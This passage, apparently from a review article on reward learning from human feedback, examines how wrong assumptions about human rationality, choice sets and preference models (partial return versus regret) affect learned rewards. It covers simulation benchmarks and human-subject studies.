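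The best-fitting β for an optimist varies from one reward to another, so an estimate made on known rewards works poorly for an unknown one. Strong optimism also produces behaviour that the Boltzmann formula can't match with any reward. The formula reproduces the behaviour of people with extreme myopia (γ = 0.1) almost perfectly, but the fitted program still does worse than the oracle because nearly every candidate reward reproduces that behaviour equally well.

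Skalse and Abate proved that a Boltzmann model with the wrong noise level still ranks all policies correctly, but their theorem assumes unlimited data and lets rewards take any size. The fitted reward can then compensate for the wrong noise level, since doubling β and halving every reward leaves all predicted choices unchanged. The theorem does not cover these results, because Ghosal and colleagues fixed the overall size of the rewards and gave the program only five responses.

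The same trade-off makes β hard to estimate in practice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating it requires a calibration reward, because ordinary feedback cannot separate β from the size of the rewards. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it may be difficult in some settings to get people to pursue a reward on request. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) instead varies β across comparisons, based on where psychological research predicts less rational choices. This improved reward learning even though the program detected biases imperfectly.

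### The same correction with seven people

Ghosal and colleagues also recruited seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards shown on screen. The team deliberately made the demonstrations difficult by having the agent move six times a second and keep sliding in its last direction if the subject pressed nothing. Subjects could take as long as they wanted on the comparisons.

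Fitting β produced better rewards from demonstrations than using the default (p = 0.02). It made no detectable difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), because people answered almost optimally and left little noise to model. The 35 trials came from only seven people, so the p-values may overstate the evidence. The null result for comparisons matters more for RLHF, which relies mostly on comparisons, but it comes from an easy task in which subjects could see the reward of every tile.

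The benefit was particularly large when the program could choose between requesting a demonstration and a comparison (p = 0.0001). In that case, β affects both which questions the program asks and how it interprets the answers. Ghosal and colleagues separated these two effects in simulation by correcting β for one at a time. When comparisons were far more reliable than demonstrations (β of 10 versus 0.1), the correct value was particularly important for choosing questions. When the default overestimated the reliability of every kind of feedback and demonstrations were the most reliable, it mattered more for interpreting answers.

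Choosing questions is part of the learning algorithm, so the same false assumption about people can do most of its harm through either the preference model or the learning algorithm. It can also have little effect, as in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), where random errors of up to 3 in the β values used to choose questions and teachers barely affected the results.

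### Being wrong about the options

To compute the probability of a choice, the Boltzmann formula also needs a list of the options the person chose from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they never notice the cheaper one in dull packaging. A program that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

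Freedman and colleagues tested this in four grids containing lava. The simulated person demonstrates the best route they know of, and the program infers how they feel about lava and time spent. The researchers drew the person's options and the program's assumed options at random, with 24 runs for each type of mismatch. They measured regret against the policy the program would have learned if it had assumed the correct options, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

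| Did the person have the best route available? | The program's list | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options the person did not have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options the person did not have | 0.228 |
| No | Does both | 2.059 |

The median regret was 0 in all five cases, so the mistake often left the policy no worse. The first two rows cancel out because swapping the lists reverses the sign of the regret when the person would pick the same route from either list. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret in that case is exactly zero, as long as each pair of lists is equally likely in either order.

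The last row is so much worse because the person's choice can be the worst option on the program's list. Suppose someone can only take routes that cross 8 or 9 squares of lava, and takes the one with 8. If the program's list has routes that cross 0, 3 and 8 squares, the person appears to have chosen as much lava as possible, and the program learns the opposite of what they want. Such failures are rare but large. The worst run had a regret of 24.7 and alone accounts for half of the mean.

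Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that random lists are unrealistic, so they added a case with a plausible human bias. The person considers only routes that end at the goal, although the best route avoids the lava and never reaches the goal. The program assumes the person considered that route and rejected it, and its regret is 0.666. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, since this makes the worst type of mismatch less likely. The problem mostly disappears with pairwise comparisons, because the options are the two segments on the screen.

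### Pairing each teacher with each learner

Most of the experiments so far pair a simple learner with a complicated person. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also pairs a complicated learner with a simple person. A robot moves among simulated pedestrians, and each of its seven possible actions leads to a spread of outcomes, estimated from 50 simulated runs. Teachers compare actions by one of two rules. Expected utility multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics, gives extra weight to losses and to rare events. With parameters taken from Tversky and Kahneman, a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain, and the paper's weighting formula can treat a 1% chance as about 8%.

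One learner assumes expected utility, while the other assumes prospect theory and estimates its parameters along with the reward. Both use the Bradley–Terry formula and the same loss, so they differ only in how they value an uncertain action. When teachers followed prospect theory, the prospect-theory learner ended with much lower regret, and more data did not eliminate the difference. An expected-utility learner can explain a teacher's fear of rare collisions only by changing the reward, for instance by penalizing collisions more than the teacher does.

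The simpler learner did better with expected-utility teachers. The richer model can also represent these teachers, since it reduces to expected utility when its extra parameters equal 1 and its reference point is zero, but it had more to estimate from the same comparisons. More data should reduce that disadvantage, but it does not correct the simpler learner's mistake about risk-averse teachers. A developer with few labels may therefore do better with a slightly wrong preference model.

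Tung and colleagues, who call their results preliminary, used five random seeds and no human subjects. Their measure of regret compares the learner's action with the one the teacher would choose given the teacher's attitude to risk. It therefore penalizes a learner that finds the right reward but ignores this attitude. That penalty is fair only if users want the robot to share their fear of unlikely events.

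The best-known simulation of partial return and regret has a different design. Knox and colleagues generated 100 random grid worlds without chance and had each preference model label its own training data, made up of pairs of three-step segments. A learner that assumed the same model then fitted a reward to those labels. Knox and colleagues called a policy near-optimal if it scored above 0.9, where random play scores 0 and optimal play 1. The number of worlds with a near-optimal policy was:

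| Comparisons | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret labels and learner | 51 | 66 | 83 | 90 | 97 | 95 | 96 |
| Partial-return labels and learner | 41 | 52 | 73 | 80 | 86 | 90 | 91 |

The regret model led at every size, by 5 to 14 worlds. Each learner assumed the correct preference model for its teacher, so the lead shows that regret labels are more informative, which is the practical counterpart of the identifiability theorems. It doesn't measure the harm of assuming the wrong model.

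The lead also depends on segment length. In a test on 30 worlds with error-free labels, partial return did better as segments grew longer and had caught up at 20 steps. Showing people longer segments can therefore make up for a less informative way of judging them.

The difference between the two preference models was much larger when outcomes were random. Knox and colleagues built worlds with a safe exit worth 50 and risky squares that give the agent a reward or a penalty with equal probability. When the reward was 1,000 and the penalty 50, the regret model led to near-optimal policies in all ten worlds and the partial return model in none. When the reward was 100 and the penalty 1,000, the partial return model failed in all ten worlds with error-free labels but succeeded in all ten with noisy ones. With two less extreme pairs of values, both models always succeeded.

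To measure the harm of a wrong assumption, Knox and colleagues also trained each learner on the other model's labels in the 100 deterministic worlds. Both did worse than on their own labels. The partial-return learner did better with regret labels than the regret learner did with partial-return labels, which fits their later finding that an optimal advantage still works when it is mistakenly used as a reward. Regret is therefore the better assumption if people judge by regret, but a riskier one than partial return if they don't.

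### What the experimenter decides in advance

Chan and colleagues used exact inference to separate the difficulty of learning from biased people from the difficulty caused by a poor inference method. Exact inference is feasible because 64 candidates, or the 1,000 that Ghosal and colleagues used, are few enough to check one by one. It adds no error of its own, so any error must come from the assumed model or from a lack of data. These experiments therefore cannot show that the preference model matters more than the algorithm. They measure headroom, in the sense used in the first section, for a system whose inference is already perfect.

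An imperfect algorithm may achieve less of that possible gain. Chan and colleagues mention an earlier attempt by Shah and colleagues to learn people's biases with a neural network. It had very limited benefit over assuming Boltzmann noise, which Shah and colleagues attributed to the network being more brittle than exact planning. If they were right, a better model of people was useful, but the algorithm kept the program from benefiting from it.

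Knox and colleagues didn't hold the algorithm completely fixed either. They tuned each learner separately, which led them to train the partial-return learner for 30,000 passes over the data and the regret learner for 5,000. Separate tuning makes the comparison fairer, but part of the remaining gap could still come from how well the tuning worked.

The experimenter also decides how wrong the assumed model is, and can increase or reduce the harm by strengthening or weakening a bias. In *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), the simulated people choose by the same Bradley–Terry formula that the learner assumes, and only their β is unknown to the learner. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses labels on whole trajectories because partial-return labels on short segments do not match human judgments. This choice separates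 the method's ability to repair a reward from its ability to cope with a wrong preference model.

Both designs are suitable for testing a learning method, but the assumed preference model can do little harm in them. It can do a lot of harm when the simulated person looks only one step ahead. Neither kind of simulation can show how far real annotators depart from the formula a developer assumes.

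## Simulated people: changing the algorithm

Most of the experiments so far kept the learning algorithm fixed and changed what it assumes about people. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark that instead varies the algorithm. The algorithms all learn from the same simulated teachers and make the same assumption about them.

### Six teachers and one assumption

The teachers compare two segments of a simulated robot's behaviour, 25 or 50 steps long, and know the true reward. Each of the last five departs from the ideal teacher in one way:

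| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Ideal | Always prefers the segment with the larger partial return |
| Noisy | Chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to partial returns |
| Mistaken | Reverses the ideal teacher's answer 10% of the time |
| Short-sighted | Multiplies each reward by 0.9 for every step between it and the end of the segment |
| Indifferent | Calls a tie if the two sums are close |
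| Skipping | Gives no answer if both sums are low |

The short-sighted teacher gives little weight to early steps. In a 50-step segment, the first step gets 0.6% of the weight of the last. Chan and colleagues' myopic people instead neglect the future.

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. PrefPPO fits a reward model and trains the policy with PPO, which uses only fresh experience. PEBBLE reuses old experience and rescores all of it whenever the reward model changes. Both used the same kind of initial exploration and the same method for choosing questions, and both fitted their rewards with the plain Bradley–Terry formula on partial returns, whichever teacher answered.

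PEBBLE did better in most tasks, with large gains on the robot arm. Both algorithms learned fairly well from the ideal, indifferent and skipping teachers, but often poorly from the noisy and mistaken ones. Smaller algorithmic choices had mixed effects. On the four-legged walking task, asking about pairs the reward model was uncertain about worked better than asking about random pairs. Changing how the questions were spread over training made little difference in most tasks.

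### Comparing the two spreads

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested three algorithms with four of these teachers (ideal, indifferent, skipping and short-sighted). The algorithms were PEBBLE, a variant called MRN designed to need fewer labels, and the paper's own method, RIME. We can use their scores to compare algorithms and teachers in the spread sense of "matters more". The middle column below gives the gap between the best and worst algorithm, with each algorithm's scores averaged over the four teachers. The last column gives the gap between the best and worst teacher, with each teacher's scores averaged over the three algorithms.

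| Task | Gap between algorithms | Gap between teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Walker (return, maximum 1,000) | 85 | 77 |
| Quadruped (return, maximum 1,000) | 94 | 119 |
| Button Press (success rate, %) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hammer (success rate, %) | 10 | 4 |

Neither choice clearly matters more than the other. With five runs per combination, only the gaps on Walker are more than twice their standard error, and those gaps are nearly equal.

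The picture changes when teachers make mistakes. The next table gives the scores for PEBBLE and RIME as the share of reversed labels rises:

| | No mistakes | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, PEBBLE | 877 | 749 | 431 |
| Walker, RIME | 959 | 909 | 741 |
| Button Press, PEBBLE | 100% | 93% | 22% |
| Button Press, RIME | 100% | 100% | 80% |

On Walker, when the rate of mistakes rises from zero to 30%, PEBBLE's score falls by 446 points and RIME's by 218. The gap between them grows from 81 points to 310. These drops probably understate the effect of the mistakes, because the learners received twice as many labels at 30% as at 10%.

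Even the ranking of the algorithms depends on the teacher. On Walker, MRN beat PEBBLE with the other four types of teacher but lost with teachers that make mistakes, averaging 537 to PEBBLE's 692 over five error rates. Cheng and colleagues also tested SURF and RUNE, which, like MRN, are designed to need fewer labels. With mistaken teachers, all three methods scored below PEBBLE on average in each of the six tasks, because a method that extracts more from each label also extracts more from the wrong ones. SURF averaged just 211 on Walker.

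### Why a new teacher is not a new preference model

The learner makes the same assumption about the teacher in all of these experiments. Changing the teacher affects both the quality of the labels and how well that assumption fits, so the gap between teachers can't be attributed to the preference model alone.

The noisy teacher chooses by exactly the formula that the learner assumes, so there is no misspecification, yet both algorithms often did poorly with it. They learned well from the ideal teacher, which never errs, even though under the formula a teacher would often err when two sums are close. Much of the gap between teachers therefore comes from how informative the labels are.

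On the four-legged task, however, Lee and colleagues found that the indifferent and skipping teachers led to better policies than the ideal one. A likely reason is that the ideal teacher reports trivial and huge differences the same way, while the learner can infer from a tie that two reward sums are close.

A mistaken teacher does both kinds of harm, because its labels carry less information and also break the learner's assumption. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes the noisy teacher as unreliable only on close comparisons, while the mistaken one corrupts easy and hard comparisons alike and so produces labels that no reward function can explain. To find out how much of the loss a better assumption could recover, a researcher would have to train a second learner whose formula includes the mistakes. Lee and colleagues deliberately withheld the type and degree of irrationality from their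 learners and suggested estimating it as future work.

Both teams tried label smoothing, which replaces a label of (1, 0) with (0.95, 0.05). Lee and colleagues saw only marginal gains. With 30% of labels reversed, Cheng and colleagues measured a score of 425 on Walker with smoothing and 431 without.

Smoothing resembles Christiano and colleagues' assumption that people pick at random 10% of the time, but it changes the labels instead of the predicted probability and has the opposite effect on the estimated reward gap. In the earlier example, flipping 10% of the labels shrinks a true gap of 3 to an estimate of 1.83. Including the random picks in the formula raises the estimate to 2.22. Smoothing the labels lowers it to 1.56, because the flips have already pulled the label frequencies toward 50% and smoothing pulls them further. These failures are therefore not evidence against correcting the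 preference model.

### A repair made in the algorithm

RIME keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but filters the labels. During training, it leaves out labels to which the current reward model assigns too low a probability, using a threshold that starts lenient and becomes stricter. It reverses labels with a probability below 1 in 1,000. A bad reward model would filter badly, so before any labels arrive, RIME trains the model to predict the bonus that the agent earns for exploring.

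The head start and the filter depend on each other more in some tasks than in others. On Walker, with 30% of the labels wrong, PEBBLE scored 431. Adding only the head start raised the score to 483, adding only the filter raised it to 457, and adding both raised it to 741. On Button Press, which had far more labels, the filter alone raised the success rate from 22% to 65%, and adding the head start raised it to 80%.

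Collecting more labels can provide some of the same improvement as changing the algorithm. When 30% of the labels were wrong, doubling the number of labels raised RIME's score from 493 to 741 on Walker and from 39% to 80% on Button Press. RIME did only slightly better than PEBBLE when it had half as many labels.

RIME changes the training procedure, but by the rule from the first section it also changes the preference model. If people choose one option 98 times in 100, the plain formula gives an inferred gap of 3.9. Once RIME starts to discard the two dissenting labels, that gap keeps growing. RIME in effect treats those labels as mistakes, which is right for the mistaken teacher. For the noisy teacher, though, those rare choices contain real information about the size of the gap. Cheng and colleagues did not test RIME with the noisy teacher.

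In a test of RIME with real people, five students with no background in robotics judged attempts at a backflip. The students disagreed with an expert's hand-written reward on nearly 40% of comparisons, yet RIME learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 of their labels and clearly beat PEBBLE. Calling this disagreement an error rate assumes that the students wanted what the expert's formula rewards and judged each attempt by adding up that reward. Some may have judged in another way.

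Random reversals are also an easy test for a filter, because the wrong labels follow no pattern. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that existing methods for noisy labels do well when every label is equally likely to be reversed, and examines errors that depend on what the segments contain. If people consistently misjudge one kind of behaviour, the reward model may learn their mistake and filter out the correct labels. B-Pref's teachers are still used, however, and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts them to feedback on single segments.

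### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

An algorithm could also learn how people plan, instead of relying on a model that someone chose. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated people who move around random 14-by-14 grids. They simulated six kinds of people: optimal planners, short-sighted ones, two types who discount the future inconsistently, and people who are over- or underconfident that their moves will succeed. They simulated each kind with and without Boltzmann noise.

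The program models the person's planning with a neural network that imitates value iteration. It fits the network to behaviour, then searches for the reward that makes the network reproduce what a new person did. One version trains the network on 7,000 tasks for which it is given the person's reward. The other is given no rewards and starts from a network that imitates optimal planning. It needs this starting point because someone who minimises a reward behaves exactly like someone who maximises its negative. Without this starting point, the program achieved only 2.6% of the possible reward.

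Shah and colleagues compared these programs with networks trained to assume optimal or Boltzmann-rational people. They also ran an exact planner that assumes optimality. Averaging their results separately for people with and without noise gives the percentage of the maximum reward that an agent earned by optimising the inferred reward:

| Human model | Planner | People without noise | People with noise | All |
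|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | Exact | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |
| Assumed optimal | Neural | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational | Neural | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Learned from known rewards | Neural | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Learned without known rewards | Neural | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |

The first two rows differ only in the algorithm. Exact planning adds 9 points when people make no random errors and less than 1 when they do. The rows with a neural planner differ in the human model. Replacing the assumption that people act optimally with a model learned from known rewards adds nothing when people make no random errors and 45 points when they do.

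Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. For optimal people, the exact planner earned 98.1% and the two learning programs about 87%, a loss of roughly 11 points. But learning the bias from known rewards gained 10 points on average over the Boltzmann assumption and 22 over the assumption of optimality. Their conclusion holds for people without noise, if the alternative is to assume optimality. The opposite is true for noisy people. When the simulated person was a noisy version of the optimal planner, the program that assumes optimality earned 8.5% with the neural planner and 8.7% with the exact one, so better planning made almost no difference while the human model was wrong.

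This is among the closest things to a direct test of the claim, but nobody ran the exact planner with the correct model of each biased person. The table therefore cannot show how much a better human model would help once planning is no longer a problem.

### Feedback that depends on the learner

Trainers can also praise or punish an agent as it acts. An algorithm then learns from a number instead of a comparison, and which algorithm works depends on what the number means.

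MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. They told each worker that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task, and the dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round every dog behaved in the "alright" way, but the feedback workers gave its first step depended on how it had behaved before. On a scale from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise), the average was 9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

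They propose that feedback tracks the advantage of an action over the learner's current policy π:

$$A^\pi(s, a) = Q^\pi(s, a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Suppose a good action is worth 2, a fair one 1 and a bad one 0. The fair action has an advantage of 1 for a learner that always chooses the bad one, and −1 for a learner that always chooses the good one. The data support the idea that feedback depends on the learner's policy better than they support this formula. When a dog always takes the same alright action, that action has an advantage of 0, yet it received the harshest average feedback.

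The COACH algorithm uses human feedback directly as an advantage, making an action more likely in proportion to the feedback it receives. An earlier algorithm, TAMER, treats each piece of feedback as an example of a fixed reward and picks the action with the highest estimated reward. If a trainer stops praising what the learner has mastered, COACH receives no feedback and does not change the policy. With TAMER, weaker praise can lower an action's estimated reward. In one test, a robot using TAMER learned from many rapid rewards to stay still near a ball. When it then received a single reward for staying still, it moved off, because the small reward had lowered the estimate for staying below the estimate for moving.

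COACH learned all five behaviours tested on the robot, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed at the two that build on earlier lessons. The trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used the kinds of feedback that COACH can exploit, so the test compares the algorithms when COACH's assumption holds but doesn't measure how often it holds.

COACH would do badly with a trainer whose feedback tracks reward. In the grid task from the first section, every move earns −1, whether it leads towards the goal or away from it, so COACH's average update would be zero. Q-learning would find the shortest route because it adds up the rewards over time. Which algorithm is better therefore depends on what the feedback means.

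### Methods that change both at once

COACH differs from TAMER both in how it interprets feedback and in how it learns, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of either difference. Many papers that introduce a new preference model have this problem. A well-known example is the comparison in the first section between P-IQL and contrastive preference learning, the regret-based method from Hejna and colleagues.

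A further experiment suggests how much the algorithm contributes. When the robot arm received exact positions as input, contrastive preference learning clearly beat P-IQL. When Hejna and colleagues used camera images instead, P-IQL improved substantially, and with one label for every two segments the methods did about equally well on most tasks. Each method used the same preference model as before. The researchers think that randomly shifting the images during training helped P-IQL estimate values better, so the improvement would have come from the algorithm.

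Tests on human comparisons gave mixed results. Contrastive preference learning outscored P-IQL 109 to 89 on one hopping task but scored lower, 48 to 72, on one walking task. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the preference model caused the lower score, because a single user had labelled the data by rules planned in advance and may not have judged by regret. But for these tests they also trained a separate network to predict the user's choices and used it to label more pairs, which adds a third difference between the methods.

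Recent papers have the same difficulty because they change the preference model and the algorithm together. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) drops the Bradley–Terry formula because it can overfit noisy labels, and also changes the learning method. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) proposes a preference model between partial return and regret. In this model, people add the rewards in a segment to their estimate of what the agent will earn afterwards if it keeps following its current policy. They therefore need to understand only that policy, not the best possible one. The accompanying algorithm updates the policy directly from such comparisons, without a reward model.

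On simulated robots, SP3O with a suitable segment length beat three other methods at the longest time horizon in every task. Its simulated teacher compared segments and had access to the reward the agent went on to collect, while the other methods' teachers compared whole runs by total reward. Assmus and colleagues gave each method the same number of steps to compare, which keeps the annotator's time comparable but produces very different numbers of labels. On a 1,000-step task, two of the other methods received 45 comparisons per update, while SP3O with 20-step segments received 2,250. SP3O's advantage could come from the preference model, the algorithm or the extra labels, and only a factorial design could separate these effects.

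Their language-model experiment removes one of these differences. They trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to write less toxic text, using preferences from an automatic scorer that didn't estimate what would come later. SP3O compared sentences, while its closest rival, P3O, compared whole outputs. The two performed very similarly with outputs of up to 64 tokens. With longer outputs, SP3O reduced toxicity in fewer training steps, but it also had more pairs to learn from at each step.

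## Experiments with human subjects

Experiments with human subjects can show which rule people follow, whereas a simulated teacher follows whatever rule its programmer picked. But with human subjects, the experimenter usually doesn't know the true reward. Knox and colleagues got around this in their 2022 paper by teaching people a reward function before asking for their preferences.

### The delivery task

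The subjects were 143 people recruited online, who learned to drive a delivery van around a grid map. The reward was shown to them as money. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. A coin paid $1 and a roadblock cost an extra $1. Reaching the destination paid $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, and either one ended the trip. After practising, each subject compared 40 to 50 pairs of recordings from a 10-by-10 map. Most recordings showed three moves, and subjects could answer left, right, same or "can't tell".

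In a made-up example, the two preference models predict different choices. Two vans start ten moves from the destination, and every short route crosses one square of brick. The first van makes three moves away from the destination on ordinary road and has a partial return of −3. The second makes three moves towards it, crossing the brick, and has a partial return of −4. The first van's partial return is higher by 1, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will choose it 73% of the time. But the first van has lost $6 compared with the best route, while the second has lost nothing, so the regret model predicts that people will choose the second van more than 99% of the time.

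Knox and colleagues dropped 58 subjects who did badly in a quiz on the rules, and another 35 who at least once preferred a crash into a sheep to no crash. That left 50 people and 1,812 preferences. The filter probably helped the regret model, which assumes that people can recognise a good decision. But people who misunderstood the prices would not have had the reward function the experiment required. The designers had also made the best route hard to work out from most squares, which puts the regret model at a disadvantage.

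Their first test involves no reward learning at all. It gives each preference model the true reward, fits one number for the overall scale, and measures the cross-entropy loss on labels held back from the fitting. In a task without chance, regret has three parts, so they also tried a model that fits a separate weight to each part:

| Preference model | Weight on value of start | Weight on rewards collected | Weight on value of end | Loss |
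|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | – | – | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Fitted weights | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.55 |

Regret predicts people's preferences better than partial return does. Its improvement over guessing is 83% of what the model with fitted weights achieves, compared with 50% for partial return. The fitted weights suggest that people care almost as much about where a recording ends as about the money earned along the way. They also suggest that people care about where it starts only half as much as the regret model implies. Adding a fixed chance of answering at random, as Christiano and colleagues did, improved none of the models.

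All the losses are high, partly because the loss on an answer of "same" is at least 0.69 under any of these models. The gap between regret and partial return is probably wider than it would be in an ordinary dataset, because Knox and colleagues deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree.

### From labels to policies

Better predictions matter to a developer only if they lead to better behaviour. To test whether they do, Knox and colleagues split the labels into equal-sized training sets, learned a reward from each set under each preference model, and computed the best policy for each reward. They scored the policies as in their simulations, where 0 represents random play and 0.9 is the threshold for near-optimal performance.

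| Labels per training set (about) | Number of sets | Which learner reached near-optimal policies | p-value for the difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 100 | Regret more often | 0.076 |
| 36 | 50 | Regret more often | 0.003 |
| 91 | 20 | Regret more often | 0.007 |
| 181 | 10 | Both always | 0.028 |
| 362 | 5 | Both always | 0.043 |
| 906 | 2 | Both always | not tested |
| 1,812 | 1 | Both always | not tested |

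The regret preference model therefore needs fewer labels. With about 181 labels or more, its policies still scored higher in all but three of the training sets, but both learners scored above 0.9, so the difference was less than 0.1. Each subject supplied about 36 usable labels, so five subjects provided enough for the choice of preference model to make almost no difference to the policy.

In this task, the model with fitted weights predicted people's preferences best, but learning with the regret model worked as well or better at every training set size.

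Knox and colleagues also tested each learned reward on 100 other maps with the same prices, where errors in a reward are more likely to show up in behaviour. With training sets of 91 and 362 labels, partial return failed to reach near-optimal policies about twice as often as regret. The two did about equally well at four of the seven training set sizes, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

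### How much the design helped each side

The reward in this task is a weighted sum of six features, and both learners knew its form. Value iteration then found the best policy almost exactly. With only six weights to learn and little room for error in planning, a poor algorithm is unlikely to have hidden the effect of the preference model.

Knox and colleagues approximated regret using a set of policies computed for randomly drawn reward functions. They removed every policy that was optimal under the true reward, which put the regret learner at a disadvantage. But they drew the random rewards from a short list of numbers that included every reward value in the task, which may have helped it. The regret learner's loss fluctuated during training, so they kept the reward function with the lowest loss instead of the last one.

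A much larger intervention helped partial return. The team collected a second round of labels only to improve the partial-return learner. With just the first round's 1,437 labels, out of 1,812 in total, the regret learner's policy scored 0.999 and the partial-return learner's scored −12.7. A van can score that far below a random driver only if it keeps driving and paying instead of finishing its trip.

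The cause is the constant that partial return cannot identify in tasks of varying length. In the first round, the two recordings in a pair always contained the same number of moves before any ending, so it was impossible to tell from the labels whether driving costs money or earns it. The second round included pairs in which a recording ends early. When Knox and colleagues removed only those pairs from the full dataset, the scores went back to 0.999 and −12.7.

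These two scores don't measure the effect of choosing the wrong preference model for real people, because the partial-return learner could have failed in the same way if every subject had judged by partial return. The fix also assumes that people treat the time after a trip as worth nothing. Other researchers deal with the constant inside the learning algorithm, for instance by normalising the rewards or penalising large ones, but the human experiment did not test those fixes. The preference model made a difference of almost 14 points on one set of pairs and less than 0.1 on a slightly larger set, so which pairs people saw mattered at least as much as the preference model.

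### Changing the person's task

If people don't follow the assumed formula, a developer can look for a better formula or for an algorithm that tolerates the mismatch. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried changing the task so that people answer as the formula predicts. Using the delivery game again, they changed how people turned the reward they were taught into preferences, without changing the reward itself.

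In the first experiment, subjects saw each recording's partial return or its regret on screen but were not told to use the number. Each group had about 40 people. This experiment is a proof of concept, because displaying these numbers requires already knowing the reward. In the second experiment, ten people per group learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised judging recordings by it, with feedback. A follow-up trained people on the delivery game and then collected their preferences in a spaceship game with different prices.

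The third experiment, with nine people per group, changed only the question. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?" A second group read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which was meant to encourage partial return, and a third read "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which was meant to encourage regret. A follow-up with ten people per group added tunnels that send the van to a random place. The tunnels make regret differ from the change in expected return, which also includes luck.

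The table shows how many choices each target model predicts correctly if it assumes that people never make mistakes:

| Change to the task | Target model | Control group | Changed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the numbers | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Show the numbers | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Train people | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Train people | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Train people, then switch games | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
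| Train people, then switch games | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reword the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Reword the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Reword the question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Reword the question, with tunnels | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |

The gains of more than six points are statistically significant, and the other four differences are not. Most of the large gains are for partial return, which people follow less closely to begin with. Regret predicted the control group's preferences better than partial return did in every experiment that compared the two. This supports the earlier finding with new subjects and under fairer conditions. In the training and question experiments, most pairs consisted of random moves from a shared starting square and were not picked because the models disagree on them. The control subjects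 had even watched their running score, which is the partial return, while they learned the game.

Training looks like the most practical of the three interventions, but its effect includes the effect of changing the question. People trained in partial return were then asked which path had the highest "score so far", so they could tell from the question which quantity to use. Rewording alone moved people 10 points towards partial return and not at all towards regret. With the tunnels, the question designed for the change in expected return made the labels significantly more likely under the regret model instead, so the effect of a wording is hard to predict.

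The comparison is also complicated because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced subjects who failed checks on comprehension and attention. In the training experiment, they replaced 9 of 19 people in the control group and 9 of 19 in the partial-return group, but only 1 of 11 in the regret group. Regret training may have helped people understand the game, but the difference also means that the control group was more strictly selected, which could hide part of the training's benefit.

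People also agreed more with the regret rule. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), those trained in regret gave their rule 6.3 on average, and those trained in partial return gave theirs 4.2. However, regret takes more effort to calculate. In the experiment that switched games, people trained in regret found it harder to concentrate and rated themselves as worse at the calculation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue kept this training from carrying over to the new game, and suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition.

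### When a better fit gives a worse policy

Each experiment also included learning rewards from the labels, and one result does not fit the idea that a closer match between people's choices and the preference model leads to better behaviour. Training people in partial return raised by 22 percentage points the share of choices that this model predicts, but the partial-return learner reached near-optimal policies less often with these labels than with the control group's.

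The likely reason is again the undetermined constant. Only 72 of the 500 pairs included a recording that ended early, because the team wanted random pairs like those a developer would normally have. When they added 50 pairs in which one van reaches the destination early, with simulated labels, the partial-return learner improved on every dataset. It had already done well without these pairs on the labels of people trained in regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that it was learning the optimal advantage and treating it as if it were a reward, as in the theory above.

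A developer who wants people to conform to a formula should therefore first ask what could be learned from their labels if they did. In most of the other comparisons, labels from the changed task led to good policies more often than the control labels did, even in the spaceship game with regret training, where the fit had not improved. These judgments come from comparing curves by eye, and in every experiment but the first, each curve reuses the labels of only nine or ten people, so small differences between curves are weak evidence.

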